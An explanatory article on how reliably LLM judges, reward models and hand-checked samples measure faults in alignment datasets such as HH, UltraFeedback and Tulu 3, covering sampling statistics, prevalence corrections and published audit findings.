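# How reliable are LLM judges, reward models and hand-checked samples for auditing alignment data?

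## Alignment data and the three ways of checking it

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on much smaller collections of examples, called alignment data. These examples come in two formats.

Instruction data are pairs of a prompt and a model answer. For example, the prompt "Make this more polite: send me the file" might be paired with the answer "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model the prompt and trains it to predict the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Usually only the answer counts toward the training loss, as in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used 200,000 such conversations. The model learns to imitate the answers, including any mistakes in them.

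A preference pair has one prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the prompt "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" might have "In November 1989" as the chosen response and "In 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up" as the rejected one. The labels only rank the two responses against each other, so the chosen one can still be bad.

Developers train on these pairs in one of two main ways. The older way fits a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the assistant toward responses that score well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) convert a score difference of Δ between two responses into a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−Δ) that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability is 50% when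 the difference is zero and about 88% when it is two. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, a swapped label pushes the assistant toward the worse response.

### Who writes the data

Much of the evidence on auditing concerns four released datasets. The oldest is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), from 2022. Crowdworkers typed messages to a language model and compared two model-written responses at each turn. For the helpful part, about 118,000 comparisons, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, about 44,000 comparisons, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the dataset labels the other one "chosen". Bai and colleagues let the workers decide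 what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to label responses. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset is old for the field but still in use, and *AlphaToken* (2026) trains on a version with 63,600 preference pairs.

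The other two hold instruction data. Tulu-3-SFT-Mix has 939,344 examples, weighted heavily toward mathematics and code. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the prompts come from volunteers, paid expert writers, logs of real users' chats, older research datasets and language models. Its makers generally kept an existing response if a person or a leading model had written it, and had GPT-4o write the rest. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples and more back-and-forth conversation. Qwen2.5-72B wrote its tasks on rewriting, summarizing and following constraints, and Llama-3.1-405B wrote the dialogues that make up its largest new component. *SmolLM2* (2025) also reports that the makers filtered those dialogues with smaller Llama models and a reward model before release. Auditing SmolTalk with a reward model therefore partly means rechecking data that a reward model has already passed.

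The collections of 2026 are larger, and models wrote even more of them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) released a text instruction mix of 3,707,851 examples and about 246,000 preference pairs. For the pairs, they kept the prompts of an existing dataset and discarded its responses and labels. A pool of 24 models wrote new responses, a Qwen3 model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became "chosen" and "rejected". NVIDIA released Nemotron-Posttraining-v3 alongside the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers a model from the same family, the open model GPT-OSS-120B supplies the responses for 4.9 million chat examples.

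Cost explains much of this shift. Cui and colleagues turned to GPT-4 because budgets, time and annotators' knowledge had kept human preference datasets small or narrow. *Tulu 3* adds that developers can tailor synthetic data to a skill they want to teach. *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already replaced human labels with a model's labels for harmlessness, while keeping human ones for helpfulness. As a rule of thumb, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic preferences as biased but not very noisy. An auditor can detect noise from disagreement between labels, but may mistake a consistent bias for quality.

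### Reading, judging and scoring

In hand inspection, an auditor sorts a subset of examples into categories, counts the examples in each, and infers each category's rate in the whole dataset. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did this for HH in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 conversations to draw up their categories, then labelled a random tenth (4,200) of the chosen conversations in the harmless part.

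An LLM judge is a general language model that receives an example and written criteria and returns a rating or verdict, often with a reason. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to annotate every example in Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk for attributes such as task type, prompt quality and response quality. A program has to parse the judge's text output, and annotation failed for up to 3% of examples. A judge can also score both responses in a preference pair. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o do this and treated a label as wrong when the rejected response scored higher. They put the two responses in random order because judges can favour a position. Xu and colleagues got finer scores from their judge by averaging the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

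A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It needs no written criteria, because its standard comes from the preference pairs on which somebody trained it. That training fixes only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means little by itself. For preference data the useful quantity is the reward gap, which Yeh and Li write as

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

where r is the reward model, x the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A negative gap suggests a wrong label. Since any one reward model has its quirks, an auditor can also form a committee. Yeh and Li used six public reward models and tried two rules: reject the label if all six scored the rejected response higher, or if more than half did.

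*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a label from a leading model at under a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated a narrower gap, with $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model's. At the 2026 prices, one pass over Tulu-3-SFT-Mix would cost less than about $9,400 with an LLM judge and at least $940,000 with people. An auditor who looks things up will also work more slowly than a crowdworker who picks the nicer answer. Reward models usually run on the auditor's own hardware, and they need less computing than a judge of equal size that explains its ratings, because they write no text.

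### What can be wrong with an example

An audit may look for any of these faults:

- A wrong label, as when the 1991 answer about the Berlin Wall is the "chosen" one.
- Two bad responses. If one gives 1990 and the other 1961, the label may rank them sensibly and the chosen response is still false. In HH, some chosen responses are harmful and won only because the alternative was worse.
- A factual error. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.
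- Harmful content, such as usable advice on committing a crime.
- An unclear prompt, or one that does not serve the dataset's purpose. Chehbouni and colleagues found "red-teaming" prompts in HH that could hardly provoke harm, including a question about whether time flows only forward.
- Duplicates and narrow coverage. *Tulu 3* warns that models asked for data at scale tend to fall into repetitive patterns, and its makers used some 250,000 invented personas to vary the prompts.
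- A systematic preference running through the whole set, for instance for longer answers whatever their content.

Checking examples one at a time cannot find the last two. Xu and colleagues found a clear case in a set of questions about images, where 97.6% of 52,944 yes-or-no answers were "yes". Each of those answers might be correct, but a model trained on them can still learn to favor "yes".

Some of these faults can be checked objectively, such as a wrong date, a program that fails its tests, or a reply that exceeds a 100-word limit. Such a check is better than an opinion. Xu and colleagues, for example, chose tool-use data whose recorded steps someone had actually executed, and dropped candidates that only a judge had filtered. Other questions are matters of taste, such as how warm, long or cautious an answer should be. Harm falls in between, since it depends on where the auditor sets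 the threshold.

This difference affects what counts as a wrong label. Yeh and Li define an incorrect label as one that marks a response as preferred although the other is genuinely preferable. That definition works well for the Berlin Wall pair. But when two answers are both correct, one short and one detailed, neither may be preferable until someone specifies which reader the answer is for. An audit of such pairs can usefully report how often raters disagree with the label, but that number should not be called an error rate.

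### Measuring the checker

Any check makes mistakes, and a few standard measures describe them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 100 of them faulty, and a judge flags 170.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of faulty examples, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of faulty examples that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound examples that it passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are faulty, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So a judge that is right about most examples of either kind can still flag more sound examples than faulty ones, and an auditor who reported the flagged share as the fault rate would put it at 17%.

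Precision is the easiest of these to measure, because it only requires reading what the check has flagged. Xu and colleagues searched their training data for passages that overlap with benchmark tests. In one multilingual dataset, the search flagged 9,114 examples. They read a random sample of 100 and estimated that 71% were genuine translations of test questions. This sample doesn't measure sensitivity, which would require reading examples that the search did not flag, and a great many of them if the fault is rare.

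Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the judge and the truth agree on 890 of 1,000 examples, so p_o is 0.89. Agreement expected by chance is 0.17 × 0.10 for "faulty" plus 0.83 × 0.90 for "sound", or 0.764. Kappa is therefore about 0.53, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 89% suggests. The correction is also useful for preference labels. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. With two options and no preference for either position, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is roughly 0.26.

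### Auditing is not curation

An audit estimates how many faults a dataset contains, while curation picks the examples that will make the best training set. Both use the same tools, and the literature often conflates them, but different mistakes are acceptable in each.

When Xu and colleagues removed examples that resembled benchmark tests, they used a strict threshold and accepted false positives. In one dataset, almost everything they removed was harmless. Discarding good data was sensible for curation because millions of examples remained, but the number of removed examples would be a badly wrong estimate of how much of the dataset had leaked from the tests.

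Auditing and curation also use different cut-offs. Djuhera and colleagues use their judge's ratings first to audit the two datasets and then to build a smaller mix from them. One of their selection rules keeps single-turn examples only if the prompt has the top rating and the response scores above the median. About half of any dataset falls at or below its own median, however good the data is. Yeh and Li's reward-gap method similarly discards the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and they report whichever percentage gave the best results. They judge the cleaning by how well the trained model performs, which is the right test for curation, but the percentage that works best need not be close to the share of wrong labels.

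A preference pair can be useful for training even if an auditor would count it as faulty. Xu and colleagues built their pairs to maximize the difference between the two responses, partly on the hypothesis that this difference, rather than the quality of either response, drives the improvement. If the hypothesis is right, a model may learn something useful from a mediocre response chosen over a terrible one, though an auditor counting bad "chosen" responses should still include the mediocre one.

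## What statistics says about small samples and imperfect graders

Suppose an auditor reads 200 randomly chosen examples from a dataset of 100,000 and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction p of the dataset is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)^200

If 1% of a dataset is faulty, a random sample of 200 examples has a 13% chance of containing no faulty ones. At 1.5% the chance falls to about 5%, so 1.5% is by convention the 95% upper limit on the fault rate when all 200 examples are clean. A dataset of 100,000 could therefore still contain about 1,500 faulty examples. For any clean sample, dividing three by the number of examples read gives roughly this limit, so 1,000 clean examples would lower it to 0.3%.

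Small samples easily miss rare faults. If 100 examples in a dataset of 100,000 give usable advice on committing a crime, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including even one (1 − 0.999^200). For a 95% chance, the auditor has to read about 3,000 examples, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Chehbouni and colleagues' sample of 4,200 HH conversations was large enough for this, but most hand inspections are much smaller.

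At still lower rates, plain random sampling rarely works. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used batches of 1,024 labelled outputs to estimate failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. In most test cases, the same number of randomly sampled outputs contained no failures. ALE amplifies the failure in the model before measuring it, which an auditor can't do to a finished dataset.

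Ten faulty examples in a sample of 200 suggest a prevalence of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9%. Halving the width of that interval requires reading roughly four times as many examples. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 200 is about as informative about the 3.7 million examples in the Apertus mix as about a set of 20,000. The same calculation applies to precision, the share of flags that are genuine. Xu and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100 that 71% of their search's flags were genuine. The interval around that estimate is about 61% to 79%, which implies between 5,600 and 7,200 leaked test questions among the 9,114 flagged examples.

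All these figures assume that every example had the same chance of selection. An auditor who reads the first 200 lines of a file may learn only about whichever source comes first.

### Reading some parts more heavily than others

An auditor who knows where faults are likely to be can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the dataset into parts and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose a keyword search for dangerous topics picks out 10,000 of the 100,000 examples. The auditor reads 100 of those and 100 of the other 90,000, and finds 40 faulty examples in the first sample and 2 in the second.

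Each example from the keyword part stands for 100 examples, and each example from the rest stands for 900, so the estimate is 40 × 100 + 2 × 900 = 5,800 faulty examples, or 5.8%. Adding up the two samples without these weights gives 42 in 200, or 21%, which is far too high because the auditor sampled the keyword part much more heavily.

The 95% margin on this estimate is about ±2.6 percentage points, compared with ±3.2 for a simple random sample of 200. Most of the uncertainty comes from the part with few faults, because one more or one fewer fault found there changes the estimate by 0.9 points. The standard rule divides the reading in proportion to each part's size times its standard deviation. Here that means reading 56 examples from the keyword part and 144 from the rest, which gives a margin of ±2.4 points. Auditors would therefore spend most of their reading outside the suspicious examples,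 which are the ones they naturally want to read.

Large weights can also make an estimate badly wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* tested a reweighting method for comparison. The method's estimates were far too low where the sample covered the failures poorly, and far too high when the sample happened to include one rare failure that dominated the estimate.

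Uneven sampling is useful when the aim is to find a checker's mistakes rather than to estimate a rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) checked its judge on 100 random outputs, but also recommends oversampling cases near the line between a safe answer and a failure to refuse, which is a good way to test the written criteria. An auditor who wants the judge's overall error rate from such a sample has to reweight the results, because the error rate on borderline cases is not the overall rate.

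### When a grader reads everything

An LLM judge or a reward model with a cut-off can grade all 100,000 examples, so sampling error almost disappears. The grader's own mistakes remain. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

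precision = sensitivity × prevalence / flag rate

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and a dataset in which 5% of examples are faulty. The grader correctly flags 3.5% of the dataset (0.70 × 0.05) and wrongly flags another 4.75% (0.05 × 0.95). Its flag rate is 8.25%, and 42% of its flags are right. The same grader does very differently on other datasets:

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
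|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 78% |
| 5% | 8.25% | 42% |
| 1% | 5.65% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 5.07% | 1.4% |

As faults become rarer, the flag rate approaches 5%, the rate at which the grader flags sound examples. In the last row, it is about 50 times the true fault rate. When faults are common, the flag rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the prevalence at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out, which is about 14% for this grader.

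More data does not reduce this bias. With 100,000 examples, the ordinary 95% interval around the flag rate runs from about 8.1% to 8.4%. With a million examples, it would be narrower but still far from 5%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of an imperfect judge, intervals built from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, except by coincidence at a few prevalences.

A grader with poor precision can still be useful for finding faults. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an auditor needs to read about 215 flagged examples for a 95% chance of seeing a real fault, instead of 3,000 random ones. But the grader has missed 30% of the faults, which make up about one in 3,200 of the passed examples. The auditor would need to read about 9,500 passed examples for the same chance of seeing one.

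### Correcting the flag rate

If the auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a little algebra turns the flag rate back into a prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for disease screening:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0325 / 0.65, which is 5%. The numerator is the share of examples flagged minus the share the grader would flag in a faultless dataset. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the grader's probability of flagging a faulty example minus its probability of flagging a sound one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when J is zero, because the flags then carry no information about faults.

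J is a better measure of a judge than how often the judge agrees with people. If 5% of a dataset is faulty, a judge that passes every item is right 95% of the time, but its J is zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that a judge can agree with the true labels at any rate short of 100% and still be useless for reducing the number of hand labels.

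The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled examples, and small errors in those estimates have large effects. If the grader's true specificity is 0.95, an auditor who estimates it at 0.93 gets a corrected prevalence of 2.0% instead of 5%, and one who estimates it at 0.97 gets 7.8%. Even 200 hand-labelled sound examples only give an estimate of specificity to within about three points either way. For a fault with a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction is practically worthless unless the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly.

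Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They also give a condition for when the correction is worth using, since an auditor with hand labels could compute the fault rate from those alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that at a prevalence of 50%, both must be at least about 85% for the corrected judge to beat the hand labels alone. At a prevalence of 5%, both must be at least about 96%. They tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

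The main attraction of Rogan-Gladen is that an auditor could measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then correct its flag rate on new datasets without more hand-labelling, even if their prevalence is different. Lee and colleagues show that this works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

But error rates often change with the material. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The uncorrected comparison put it 13 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction shared by both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

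This is a danger for datasets such as UltraFeedback and the Apertus preference pairs, whose responses come from many models. If a judge catches one model's mistakes more easily than another's, a single pair of error rates will not fit them all, and a comparison between two sources could even rank the worse one higher. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval, along with how many hand labels were used in the correction and where they came from. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a more favorable result.

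*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative for auditors who have very few hand labels. It sets limits on how high the judge's error rates could be and uses those limits in the estimate, so the result depends on whether the limits are right.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For an audit it works like this:

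1. The judge grades every example in the dataset. In the running example it flags 8.25%.
2. The auditor draws a small random sample and labels it by hand without looking at the judge's verdicts. Say that 10 of 200 examples are faulty, or 5%.
3. The auditor compares the two on that sample. Say the judge flagged 17 of the 200, or 8.5%: it caught 7 of the 10 faulty examples and wrongly flagged 10 sound ones. Its estimated bias is 8.5% − 5%, or 3.5 points.
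4. The auditor subtracts this bias from the flag rate for the whole dataset. The estimate is 8.25% − 3.5%, or 4.75%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the hand-labelled examples are a random sample of the dataset. A bad judge only widens the interval. An auditor who has the dataset can easily draw a random sample, so random sampling is usually a safer assumption than Rogan-Gladen's constant error rates.

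It does not always improve on the hand labels, however. In the sample above, the judge and the auditor disagree on 13 examples but only 10 are faulty, so estimating the judge's bias is noisier than estimating the fault rate directly.

A later version called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

prevalence = hand-labelled rate + λ × (flag rate in the dataset − flag rate in the hand-labelled sample)

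With λ = 1 this is the four-step method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the hand labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the hand labels. Here it is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 4.9%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a well-chosen λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the hand labels alone.

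With the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and in Lee and colleagues' paper, one can compare all these options on the running example, with 200 hand labels and a true prevalence of 5%:

| Method | Centred on | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flag rate, uncorrected | 8.25% | ±0.2 |
| Hand labels alone | 5% | ±3.0 |
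| Rogan-Gladen | 5% | ±5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5% | ±3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 5% | ±2.6 |

The uncorrected flag rate looks by far the most precise, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Of the others, only the tuned version does better than ignoring the judge, and only slightly. Chen and colleagues prove that the order of the last three rows holds in general for large samples, with Rogan-Gladen always having the widest interval unless the judge is perfect.

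They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were poor at predicting which answer people preferred, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and models, the interval around the judge's raw win rate didn't contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of much use. Each split had 41 to 49 human labels, and by the ordinary formula those labels alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points, narrower than the tuned method's. With judges this weak, the correction removed the bias but didn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

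Choosing which examples to label by hand, instead of picking them at random, can help a little. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that learns which examples are most useful to label by hand. It needed 10.4% fewer hand labels than random selection to reach an interval six points wide. Simply picking the examples on which the judge was least certain was no better than random selection, and picking those on which judges disagreed was markedly worse. Unlike ordinary intervals, the method's intervals also stay valid if the auditor keeps checking them and stops once they are narrow enough. With any such selection, each hand label has to be weighted in inverse proportion to its example's chance of being picked, as in stratified sampling.

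### How much labelling a judge can save

If a judge can at best stretch a set of hand labels, how far can it stretch them? Dorner and colleagues proved a limit. They measure the saving as a factor: if 200 hand labels plus a judge give as precise an estimate as 400 hand labels alone, the factor is two. Their first result is that no unbiased method can do better than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this bound when the judge has graded a very large number of examples. Past that point more grading does not help, because the limit depends only on how good the judge is.

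Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. They were considering evaluations of new models, the newest of which may well be better than any available judge. If a model gets 90% of questions right and the judge's verdicts are right no more than 90% of the time, the judge can reduce the number of hand labels needed by at most half.

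For an audit, the model's score corresponds to the share of sound examples, so the condition is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are faults in the dataset. Even a good judge can easily meet this condition when faults are rare. The grader in the running example is wrong on 6.25% of examples, while 5% are faulty, so the limit applies. Its actual factor is 1.36, so 200 hand labels combined with the grader are as informative as about 272 hand labels alone. When only 0.1% of examples are faulty, the same grader's factor is 1.01, so it saves about 1% of the hand labels.

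The proof assumes that:

- the true labels are yes or no, and so are the judge's verdicts
- the auditor picks the hand-labelled examples uniformly at random
- the estimate is unbiased and makes no use of what is in each prompt
- the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation.

Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts improves the estimate, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a similar limit of two still holds for prediction-powered inference. Stratified sampling could in principle beat the limit, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. They tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and the factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

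The last assumption is the one most worth trying to avoid. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as there are faults, the limit rises from two to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, for example when the judge has a reference answer to compare with. Better judges also help, but only if they improve faster than the data. When the best models also write the training examples, the remaining faults tend to be fewer and harder to spot.

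Real savings have mostly been below the limit. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers with expert ratings, GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Dorner and colleagues also found that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference to language models rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. These judges all date from 2024 or before. A current judge could do much better on the same exam questions, which would change the measured factors but not the theorem.

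### If the hand labels are wrong

Every correction in this section treats the hand labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people do not disagree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. But people who read alignment data make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into the corrected estimate. Suppose the auditor catches every faulty example but also marks 5% of the sound ones as faulty. If 5% of the dataset is faulty, the hand-labelled rate will be close to 9.75%, and prediction-powered inference will converge on the same figure. More hand labels will only narrow the interval around it.

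Sometimes the "hand" labels come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 software directories. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that, for most of the test set, it therefore measured how well a judge agrees with another model.

One remedy is to treat the human reviewers as imperfect graders too. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on detecting faults in industrial machines from their vibrations, applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to its reviewers. It assumes that they wrongly flag 5 to 10% of fault-free recordings in the easy groups and 15 to 30% in the group with the most hard cases. In a blind test on the hardest cases, they wrongly flagged 58%. An auditor of alignment data could make the same kind of correction by having experts recheck part of the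 hand-labelled sample with more time and better sources. The auditor would then have to trust the experts' labels as the standard.

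## What people found when they read the data

When Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH, they knew of no earlier outside audit of a preference dataset. They read only chosen conversations from the harmless part. After the first 400, they settled on three categories and applied them to a random 4,200:

| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
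| Unhelpful | Does no harm only because the model fails: it writes nonsense, repeats the question or doesn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives the user what they asked for, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

One unhelpful response to a request for a list of perverse words was just the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>". When a user wanted to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, the model gave a harmful response that recommended buying a slave on the dark web.

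The sampling error on each share is only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so reading all 42,000 conversations would hardly change the result, but defining the categories differently would. For example, the three categories are defined for harmful requests, but some users' requests were harmless. One user asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and a plain, friendly answer to that doesn't clearly fit any category.

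### "Less harmful" and "harmless"

HH's labels only rank two responses, whereas the audit judged the chosen one by itself. In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame somebody for murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. In the chosen response, the assistant asks whether there are other homeless people to choose from. In the rejected one, it proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The label may well be right, but both responses are harmful, which Chehbouni and colleagues call an "illusion of choice".

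So 43.7% is not the share of wrong labels. The audit doesn't estimate that share, which would require comparing both responses in each pair, as a separate relabelling of 160 HH examples did. From the same readings, an auditor could honestly report very different fault rates:

- 44%, if a fault is a harmful chosen response.
- 88%, if the chosen response also has to be competent.
- No figure at all, if a fault is a label that ranks the two responses wrongly.

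Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to consider only harm. By that standard, choosing gibberish over a racist answer was correct.

The most useful definition depends on how a developer will use the data. Chehbouni and colleagues fine-tuned their own test models on the chosen responses, then applied DPO to the pairs. During fine-tuning, the model imitates the chosen responses, so a harmful one does damage even if the rejected one was worse. During DPO, the pair about the homeless man still pushes the model in roughly the right direction.

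BeaverTails, another preference dataset, avoids the ambiguity by having annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm and rank the answers separately. By these marks, 45% of the preferred answers were harmful, close to the figure for HH. The auditors also read the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found them better, with 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

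### How far two readers agree

Each of the 4,200 conversations had only one reader, one of the paper's authors. To see how much that mattered, the team compared two sets of labels for 400 conversations. The totals were almost the same: 184 and 183 unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, 54 and 60 acceptable. (The second set adds up to 413, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong.) But kappa was only 0.50, which with these totals means the readers agreed on about 70% of the conversations.

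About 120 conversations therefore got two different labels, but the totals stayed stable because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. In one case, a lukewarm answer about Black Lives Matter, one reader thought the answer was harmful and the other found it acceptable. The overall shares are much more reproducible than the individual labels, but they could still be wrong, since two readers with the same idea of harm would arrive at similar totals even if most other people disagreed with both.

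The auditors also tried to automate the labelling by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on their labels. They tested this classifier on a tenth of the labelled conversations. It correctly classified 81% of the harmful ones, 79% of the unhelpful ones and 52% of the acceptable ones, though there were only about 50 acceptable conversations in the test. Across the whole harmless part, the classifier put a similar share of conversations in each category as the hand labels did. Here too, similar shares can hide individual mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The auditors trusted their own labels more.

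They had less success with an LLM judge. They gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a few examples of the categories, but found its output too noisy to use. This is weak evidence about current judges, because that judge dates from 2024 and the audit reports no error rates for it.

A later judge did much better on the simpler question of whether a response is safe or unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's labels with those of human annotators on 500 responses from models that accept audio. They agreed on 90.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.81. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people called unsafe, but it flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 that people called safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest an alternative. Many acceptable responses in HH do the same, so a judge that made the same mistake would make HH look worse than it is.

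### Checking synthetic instruction data

The best-known hand check of instruction data is much smaller. In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 expanded 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions, with 82,000 example inputs and outputs. One of the authors read 200 randomly chosen instructions with one example each, and answered three questions about them:

| Question | Yes |
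|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at doing them. Close to half of the examples had at least one fault, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The result also depends on one person's judgment.

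Wang and colleagues were not very worried by the fault rate, because most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or at least in the right format. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. The data were useful even with that many faulty examples.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford used the Self-Instruct method with a newer OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that many developers later translated and cleaned. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) compared 100 examples from a Japanese machine translation of Alpaca with 100 from a new Japanese dataset, also made with Self-Instruct. The new examples were much better, although 6 of the 100 violated the expected format. The translated examples had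 problems such as a phrase meaning "valid command sequence" where a Japanese speaker would say "appropriate instructions".

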